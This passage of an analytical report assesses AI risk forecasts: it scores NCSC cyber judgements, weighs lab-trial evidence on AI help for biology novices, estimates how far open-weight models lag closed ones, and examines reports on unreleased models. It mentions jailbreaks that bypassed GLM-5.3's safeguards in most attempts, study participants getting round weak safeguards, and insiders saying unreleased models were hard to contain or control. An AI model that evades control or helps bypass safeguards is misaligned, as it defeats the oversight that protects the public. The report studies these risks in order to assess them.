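Data on how attackers got in is not very diagnostic either. Constantin reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or exploiting internet-facing software. This is consistent with another judgement from May 2025, that AI would highly likely improve existing methods rather than create new ones. But an attacker who used AI to find an unknown flaw in a public website would fall into the same four categories as one who used no AI.

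Outsiders cannot check two other judgements against events. The first is about what malware a foreign state has stored, which only intelligence agencies could know. The second, about critical systems, assumes that defences lag or stay the same, so it is neither right nor wrong if organisations improve them. The NCSC also did not say how to measure vulnerability.

The judgement about fully automated attacks is harder to test than it looks, because "development" is ambiguous. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in April 2026, so someone who counts laboratory demonstrations could say that such attacks have already been developed. That result would not count for someone who requires a real attack with no human involvement, and neither would the Chinese operation, because people still approved its main decisions.

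The deadline is also unclear, because "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. In its November headline, the NCSC equated "by 2028" with "within two years", which suggests late 2028. On that reading, the judgements for 2027 have about a year left.

### The Brier score

The Brier score for a set of judgements is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The calculation below uses the midpoint of each range on the yardstick.

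| Judgement | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less-skilled attackers get much better at phishing | 0.975 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Capable groups sell AI-enabled tools | 0.975 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Advanced uses before 2025 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Only capable attackers gain in malware | 0.85 | 0 | 0.7225 |
| Skilled attackers automate for evasion and scale | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| Mean | | | 0.167 |

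Using the ends of the ranges instead of the middles gives a result between 0.14 and 0.20. The judgement about automated attacks would change the result to 0.15 if the answer is no and to 0.22 if it is yes. The choice of definition therefore affects the result more than the width of the ranges does.

Five judgements are far too few to show how good the NCSC's forecasts are. The miss on malware accounts for 86 per cent of the score, which would be 0.03 without it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get at least one of two "highly likely" judgements wrong 28 per cent of the time (1 − 0.85²), if the two were independent, and would expect a score of about 0.10 on these five. Anyone who selects judgements after the event can also change the score by choosing different ones.

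Easy judgements inflate the NCSC's score. Five of the six key judgements in the May 2025 assessment use the words "almost certainly", and one of those five is that insufficient cyber security will increase attackers' opportunities. A fair test would compare the NCSC's scores with those of other forecasters who answered the same questions on the same day.

### Too cautious about ability, unproven on damage

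The NCSC mostly expected AI's hacking ability to develop more slowly than it did. In January 2024 its analysts thought AI would mainly help attackers with social engineering (tricking people), and that malware and exploits would still depend on human experts. Within 20 months, someone who could not write ransomware without AI was selling it. The assessment's assumption of no breakthrough doesn't excuse this miss, because the sales came before Mythos and within the two years the assessment covered. The analysts were right that advanced uses would not arrive before 2025, but the Chinese operation took place that year.

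British intelligence analysts had changed their minds on the main point by May 2025, when they judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be in finding and exploiting software flaws. They gave no measure of "most significant", but the large gains in exploitation that testers found in 2026 make this look like their best judgement. They also wrote that "technical surprise is likely". Their estimate of a 25 to 35 per cent chance of fully automated attacks already looks low if simulations count, though it is too early to say if only real attacks do.

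The agency's language has since become stronger. In early December 2026 it published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

The NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would make cyber attacks more numerous and more harmful. It is harder to say whether this was overconfident, because published figures neither confirm nor refute the judgement. A model can improve quickly with little effect on victims if defenders also improve or criminals already have easier ways to break in.

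### Making the 2028 judgements easier to score

The yardstick makes the probability in a judgement precise, but not the event being judged. In 2024 the analysts ranked AI's help to attackers as "minimal", "moderate", plain "uplift" or "significant", without defining these terms. Constantin quotes a judgement for 2028 that hostile states will "routinely" use AI to achieve their goals, which few future events could contradict. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports another judgement for 2028, made in June 2026, that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure.

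The ransomware judgement is the easiest to score because it specifies a kind of attack, a target and a date, and a single case would settle it. It still needs a definition of AI-powered malware, which could mean malware written by AI or malware that uses an AI model while running. It also needs a country, an exact deadline and someone to decide whether the forecast came true. A better version would be: "By 31 December 2028, the NCSC will publicly confirm a ransomware attack on a British operator of critical infrastructure in which the malware used an AI model while running."

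That version should have a lower probability than the original, because victims and agencies keep some attacks secret. If an attack of this kind has an 85 per cent chance of happening, and the NCSC would confirm half of such attacks in time (an illustrative figure), the chance of public confirmation is 0.85 × 0.5, or about 43 per cent. An outsider who saw no confirmation by the deadline would learn little about whether the original judgement was wrong. The NCSC could avoid this problem by recording the outcome of each judgement internally and publishing only the overall score.

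## Can AI help novices with laboratory biology?

Nobody wants to wait for an attack to find out whether AI helps untrained people misuse biology, so the evidence has to come from written tests and from trials on harmless laboratory tasks. Language models have outscored experts on written tests since early 2025. But in the largest laboratory trial, only 5 per cent of novices with access to the models completed the main tasks, compared with 7 per cent of those who had only the internet. The trial is weak evidence about today's models because it used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out that they double a novice's chance of success.

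### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers sometimes say they cannot rule out that a model would help someone make a weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The company therefore treated the model as if it could and applied the corresponding safeguards.

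Such a statement describes the state of the evidence, not the size of the ability. Someone could make it whether they thought the ability 10 per cent likely or 90 per cent likely. Precautions can be sensible even at low probabilities. If safeguards cost $1 million, say, and would prevent a $50 million loss if the model has the ability, they are worth having whenever the probability that it does is above 2 per cent. The safeguards are therefore poor evidence that the model is dangerous, just as the restricted release of Mythos Preview was poor evidence of its hacking ability.

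In September, Anthropic went further in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which states that the model could meaningfully help such a person make a known weapon, though the company is somewhat uncertain about this. Because this is a positive claim, it needs evidence that the model can provide such help.

Anthropic's uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with AI than without it, provide only a little evidence on this question. One trial in June gave the model to seven chemists with doctorates and compared them with three who had only the internet. Another used five teams of three, each including a biologist with a doctorate. These teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. The participants were better qualified than the people described in the company's threshold, and they worked on paper rather than in a laboratory.

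An outside summary of Anthropic's April system card, *Section 2*, reports that people using Mythos Preview, the newest of three models, made an average of 4.3 critical errors in a virology planning trial. The average was 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Because people averaged one fewer error with Opus 4.5 than with its successor, differences of that size may be noise.

### Four assumptions between a test score and real help

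A key assumptions check starts from the conclusion. Here, the conclusion is that an untrained person with a current model has a real advantage in the laboratory, because models outscore experts on written tests. That conclusion depends on at least four assumptions.

| Assumption | Mark | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Written troubleshooting predicts success in the laboratory | Unsupported | High scores are a poor guide to practical help |
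| Novices can get good answers and use them | Supported on a computer, contradicted for one laboratory task | Skilled users benefit long before novices do |
| AI adds something to an internet search | Supported on a computer, unsupported in the laboratory | The model gives people nothing they lacked before |
| The models in the trials stand for current ones | Contradicted | The trials cannot show how much today's models help |

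Sceptics need the last assumption too, because they cite a trial of old models as evidence that AI gives little help now.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that represented the skills needed to build a virus. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI blocked. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the scientists who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

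Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80 and 62 per cent (p = 0.025). But the researchers tested several tasks in two sets of participants, which made a result like that more likely to occur by chance.

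The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers recorded. These results provide far fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step of a task has already passed the earlier ones.

### What the null result excludes

People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial's data therefore fit anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters to AI multiplying them by about two and a half. A null result means that "no effect" fits the data, but here many other values fit too. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

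The trial had low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 per cent of people to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12.4 per cent.

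The main result should change people's minds only a little. The observed counts are about 2.6 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it doubled people's chances of success, when each hypothesis is given the baseline success rate that best fits the data. Someone who began with even odds between those two hypotheses would end at 72 per cent for no effect. The counts are about 7 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it tripled people's chances, which is stronger evidence but still not decisive.

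The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. A rough calculation from the same counts gives an interval from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it, a gain of 15 points, which is outside that interval. But their forecast also implied that AI would multiply a novice's chance of finishing by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval for the ratio, so they may have been right about the ratio even though they were wrong about how many novices would finish. The ratio matters a great deal for a rare disaster, because doubling a tiny risk doubles the expected harm.

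Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after the trial because so few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that the effect is positive. This is the trial's best single estimate, and it suggests a modest benefit. But small benefits can compound over a long project. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three independent tasks, it would make success at all three 2.9 times as likely.

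### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Many sceptics think the trial showed that text cannot replace hands-on skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits that view because videos show what a technique looks like. People with AI also came to think less of its help over the eight weeks. This fits the sceptics' view, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the advice was often wrong.

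Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that it often was. They and their colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, went through the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one task that begins with a choice people can make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who began the task seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 of those 56 (21 per cent) finished it, so the obstacle appeared to be a lack of hands-on skill.

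According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 60 people used an approach in their last attempt that could have worked, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even at that rate, more than half would have failed with good advice, so both choosing an approach and carrying it out were obstacles.

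In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) divide hands-on skill into basic techniques, which people can learn in weeks or months, and expert judgement, which takes years. They argue that critics treat the two as a single barrier and so exaggerate it. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, far more than the researchers had expected. But many of the quick learners they cite, such as biology students, had teachers, whereas the novices in the trial had none, and about 94 per cent of those novices did not complete the core tasks.

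Judgement is hard for models as well. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on the records from 20 real points at which a laboratory had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A novice, unlike an expert, usually could not supply such a hint. The criteria were based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent may have lost marks for a different but sensible choice.

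Most written tests leave out the difficulty of noticing a problem, because the question already points to it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* raises a related concern that benchmarks built from published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, with access to either mid-2025 models or only the internet. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 to 17 per cent, or about 3.4-fold. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio (with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87).

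That interval lies well above 1, so AI clearly beat internet search on these tasks. But the sample was less broad than the total of 57 people suggests. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. The other 47 did longer programming tasks, usually one each.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, experts scored 22 per cent and novices without AI scored 5 per cent. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so the result does not mean that a novice with AI knows as much as an expert with AI.

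The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49 per cent alone, while novices using them scored 25 per cent. Novices may therefore fail to ask for good answers that a model could give, or may not recognise them. Most novices checked the models' answers, but they lacked the knowledge to do it well.

In one exception, novices scored 53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without it. Everyone in that test had received the most relevant scientific paper, so AI may help mainly by finding information and add little once people have the right source. The test is only weak evidence for this, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

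### Newer models and who can use them

Models have improved a good deal since the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. On the virology test, the newest OpenAI model scored about 61 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Its score was only about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in biological ability. A repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift, given these results, but nobody knows how much.

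A model's abilities also differ from the help the public can get from it. SecureBio's score comes from a version of the model with its biology filters off and leaves out questions the model refused. Anthropic gives the public Claude Fable 5.2, which has biology safeguards, and reserves the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for organisations it has approved. Safeguards in mid-2025 were weak, since about 90 per cent of the people with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting round them. A trial with the filters off measures the help available if safeguards fail. To measure the model and its safeguards together, researchers would have to test the public product.

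Automation could eventually make hands-on skill matter less. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and operate the equipment. People still had to build and stock the laboratory and deal with breakdowns, and its creators did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work.

### A trial that separates advice from skill

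The two sides can agree that models score highly, that their advice has improved and that novices with AI do better at tasks on a computer. They differ most over the first assumption in the table, that good written advice is enough to improve results in the laboratory. If it is, better models should soon help novices much more, but even perfect answers will make little difference if novices fail because they lack hands-on skill.

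Simply repeating the 2025 trial with current models would not fully settle this, because another null result could mean either that the advice was still poor or that advice does not help. A better trial would divide novices at random into three groups working on the same harmless tasks. One would have the internet, one would have the internet and a current model, and one would have the internet and written advice from experts, who could answer questions but not demonstrate anything. The explanations predict different results:

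- If hands-on skill is the obstacle, all three groups should finish at about the same rate.
- If bad advice was the obstacle and current models have overcome it, the groups with a model and with experts should both do clearly better than the internet group.
- If current models still give novices bad advice, only the group with experts should do clearly better.

The trial would need a higher baseline success rate than in 2025. At a baseline of 6.6 per cent, it would need about 250 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. If more time or easier tasks raised the baseline to 20 per cent, about 60 per group would be enough. Extra time is the better choice because results from easier tasks would be weaker evidence about difficult projects.

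METR (2026) puts the cost of the first trial, which one of its researchers helped to run, at $1.9 million and says that adding another model would be fairly simple. Finding skilled staff was harder than finding money, since the trial took four people more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about every six months, because four new frontier models came out during this one. As with the trials of programmers, results for a particular model will soon be out of date. The result from the group with expert advice would stay useful for longer, because it would show how much written help of any kind can do for a novice.

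## How far do open-weight models trail the best closed ones?

Filters and access rules like those on Claude Mythos 5.2 work only while the developer controls the model. People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so anyone preparing to counter misuse wants to know how soon open models will match today's closed ones. Estimates from the past year put the lag at about two to ten months. Much of that spread comes from choices about what to compare and which dates to count from. The main factual disagreement is over whether open models do as well on new, private tests as they do on public ones.

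### The rival figures

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one of the shortest recent estimates of the gap. It uses the Progress Index, a scale that the company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The best open model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

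In hacking the lag looks longer. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, reported for Epoch AI in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months before. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. (The British institute's earlier trends report had said four to eight.)

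The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, compares each Chinese model with the American ones it most resembles. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) implies a lag of about six months overall and four in hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's newest assessment, from September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open model at hacking.

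The longest estimate comes from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. It puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

These estimates cover different open models, which might explain why they differ. But GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026, has at least four different lags of its own:

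| Test | Closed model with a similar result | That model's release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests and AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's tests overall | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

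The comparison with GPT-5.4 comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models. Since the open model and its release date are the same throughout, the choice of test alone changes the estimated gap by more than three months. AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going.

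### How to calculate a lag

Let F(t) be the best score that any closed model had reached by date t, and let s be the open model's score. The lag at date t is

t − u, where u is the earliest date on which F(u) ≥ s.

For example, in Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. Among closed models, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, scored 153.5. Kimi therefore trailed the closed frontier by 153 days, or about five months.

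If Kimi had scored 149.9, GPT-5 would have been the first closed model to match it, and the lag would have been 8.4 months. That 1.7-point difference is well within the margin of error, since Epoch's interval for Kimi runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The best closed score rises in jumps as new models are released, so a small error in one model's score can change the estimated lag by the whole time between two releases.

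Epoch allows for this uncertainty by recalculating the scores many times from resampled benchmark results. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Under this lenient rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It would be six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's.

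The measured lag also depends on the date chosen. Willison (2026) records in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, when the lag was 64 days, and by 3 December it was 93 days although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model arrives. For example, if each new leading open model came out 64 days behind and led for 90 days, the average lag would be 64 + 45 = 109 days.

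When the frontier rises steadily, there is a simpler formula:

lag = gap in points ÷ points gained per year.

If the frontier rises 14 points a year, a gap of 7 points is six months. If the pace doubles to 28 points a year, the same gap is three months. An open developer could therefore seem to be catching up while staying 7 points behind. This may explain part of the narrowing that AISI measured in hacking, because closed models were improving quickly at the time.

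Raschka's scores also show that points translate poorly into time. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 14 points and 84 days ahead of Amazon Ergo, and 31 points and 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.2.

People also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. On the Intelligence Index, it peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months for the period up to October 2025, so its later figure of four months suggests a slight widening. Saturated benchmarks also complicate comparisons over long periods. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argued in August that no fixed set of benchmarks can compare models of every era.

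### Tuning, price and access

Training a model on material that resembles a public benchmark raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI thinks open developers may do this more aggressively than closed ones, and that its estimate of the gap may therefore be too low. The four-month difference between public and private benchmarks fits that explanation. But the eight private benchmarks test different things from the nine public ones, so open models may simply be weaker at what the private ones measure.

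A tester could separate the two explanations by writing fresh questions to match a public benchmark in subject and difficulty. The extra effect of tuning on the open model would be

(open model's public score − its fresh score) − (closed model's public score − its fresh score).

Suppose the open model's score falls from 70 to 58 per cent on the fresh questions and the closed model's falls from 78 to 74. The effect is the difference between the two falls, 12 − 4 = 8 points, which widens the gap between the models from 8 points to 16. An equal fall in both scores would mean only that the fresh questions were harder.

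Lower prices can shrink or reverse the gap by allowing more attempts. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so one Opus attempt cost as much as about 45 DeepSeek attempts. If attempts at a harder task were independent and cost the same, a model with a 5 per cent success rate would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts. Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes solves the task and someone can recognise a success. The best open models are also no longer so cheap. Willison lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol, another closed model.

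The lag also depends on who can use the closed model. All these estimates start from a model's release, so if a laboratory used a model privately for two months first, open models would trail what the laboratory had by two months more than the estimates show. For a criminal the comparison may go the other way, because an open model can be the best hacking tool available to someone whom closed developers would refuse. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but the point does not depend on the exact figures.

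A lag in months also doesn't show whether a model is already dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

### Team A and Team B in 1976

The dispute suits a Team A/Team B exercise, although the original one is mostly a warning about how to set one up. In 1976 critics of the CIA thought its estimates of Soviet nuclear strength were too reassuring. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let outside experts see the secret evidence and write assessments to rival those of the agency's own analysts, who were Team A. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best-known outside group, which examined Soviet aims.

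Pipes's team concluded that the CIA had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. The team believed Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The findings reached the press before the end of the year and helped opponents of arms control.

Many of the team's details were wrong. The team expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. The team also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean the Soviets had already deployed one. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, later judged that nearly all of the team's criticisms were mistaken. Team A made mistakes too. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency had repeatedly overestimated how fast Moscow would modernise its nuclear forces.

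The organisers had deliberately picked people for Pipes's team who took a grim view of Moscow. Real dissenters like these tend to be more useful than an assigned devil's advocate, but nobody on the team was likely to challenge its conclusion. The two sides also answered different questions, since the CIA's analysts mostly estimated forces while Pipes's team wrote about intentions. In a fair contest over open models, both teams would answer the same question and neither would treat missing evidence as support.

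### The same evidence argued both ways

Suppose both teams have to take the best open-weight model available on 3 December 2026 and say how long before that date the public could first use an equally capable closed model.

The team arguing for a small gap would put it at about three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from September on a scale built to measure the gap. It launched in second place on the Intelligence Index with 55 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 53. The longer estimates mostly concern hacking or older open models. Hacking scores are also a poor guide to Kimi's general ability, because Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's skill at writing exploits before releasing it (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

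Their opponents would say the lag is at least six months, and perhaps nine. The three-month figure comes from public benchmarks, and on private ones open models were eight to ten months behind. Long lags also appear outside hacking. Epoch AI found one of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs, and CAISI found one of six months across all its tests of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind on the Progress Index at its release. Yet it scored 32 per cent on a hacking test on which the top American models averaged 76, as Shen reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro also lost its second place, and by 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model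 Level* (2026).

The second team's last point is weaker than it looks, because losing ground to later models shows that the frontier moved, not that Kimi was further behind at launch than people had thought. The first team's argument has a weak point too, because the team has no private results for Kimi K3.1 Pro and assumes they would resemble the public ones.

Both teams can accept every number the other cites. They part over whether public scores are a fair sample of what a model can do. Most of the other differences are matters of definition:

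| Choice | Example | Resulting lag |
|---|---|---|
| Count to the launch, the release of the weights or today | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.7, 2.1 or 3.1 months |
| Count a statistical tie as catching up, or require a higher score | Epoch's average for early 2026 | 4 or 6 months |
| Which ability to test | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 to 6.7 months |
| Use public or private benchmarks | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 4–6 or 8–10 months |

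Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag and Epoch's of six to seven months do not conflict, because one is about general ability and the other about hacking, and they concern different open models. Most of the apparent dispute would disappear if people agreed on what to measure, which dates to use and how to treat ties. The lag would still differ by about four months between public and private benchmarks, and agreeing on definitions can't settle whether tuning causes that difference.

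### A fresh private test

An independent body such as AISI or CAISI could write about 200 new tasks, half matched to public benchmarks and half drawn from ordinary work that no benchmark covers. It would give them to Kimi K3.1 Pro and to the leading closed models of the past year, with the same budget and elicitation effort for each. It would run the open model on its own computers and get the closed models' developers to agree not to keep the questions, since they could otherwise train later models on the private tasks.

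Two hundred tasks would probably be enough if the frontier is moving quickly on them. On Epoch's furniture test the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, or about 5 points a month. For two models that each solve about half of 200 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.05,

or 5 points, which is about one month of progress at that rate. The test could then easily tell a lag of three or four months from one of eight to ten.

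If the small-gap team is right, Kimi should match Fable 5.1 on both halves of the test. If tuning explains the gap, Kimi should drop further than the closed models on the tasks that imitate public benchmarks, and match only a closed model from the spring or earlier. If Kimi holds up on those tasks but falls behind on the ordinary work, the private benchmarks were measuring a real weakness that has little to do with tuning. The testers would need new questions for each later round and should start within days of an open model's release so that the lag does not grow while they work.

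## What can unreleased models do?

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones leave out unreleased models. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026) that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Outsiders cannot examine those models, which makes this the dispute most like ordinary intelligence work. There is good evidence that stronger models exist, but the evidence of how much stronger they are is thin and comes mostly from the companies.

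### One report and its echoes

Mills cites more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said the strongest models had been hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

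OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company confirms or denies that the unreleased models are far more powerful. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because a company might want to hide a huge lead from rivals or let a flattering rumour stand if its lead were small.

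Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small share of the staff at two large companies. If the companies employed 5,000 people between them, for example, two dozen would be about one in 200. Some of Mills's sources also worked elsewhere, and worried people are probably the most likely to talk to a reporter. We can conclude that some insiders are alarmed, but not how many.

Other outlets repeated the story within hours. TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) and Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) both relied on Axios, so an analyst checking information quality would count all three as one report. Much of the American case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories similarly came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account.

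### Two other sources

Anthropic described one unreleased model, "Model 2", in its August risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily and that it was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

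Model 2 did outscore Mythos 5 on one test, which measured whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. But the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, higher than Mythos 5, so the test may not rank models reliably.

The explanation for why Model 2 was not released changed as it was repeated. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the experimental versions it routinely trains without intending to release. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says instead that the company was withholding the model because of safety concerns. Mowshowitz considers danger a plausible reason, but suggests that Model 2 may just be specialised for internal work.

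METR counts as the third source because its staff read a private version of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

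### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. It gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the claim.

| Letter | Source | Number | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Reliable in most cases | 2 | Likely to be true |
| C | Reliable in some cases | 3 | Could be true |
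| D | Often unreliable | 4 | Open to doubt |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Unlikely to be true |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

The letter depends on the source's record, so a new source gets an F, which means its reliability is unknown rather than poor. The number depends on how well the claim fits other information. Analysts are supposed to choose the two separately, because a source's record doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true.

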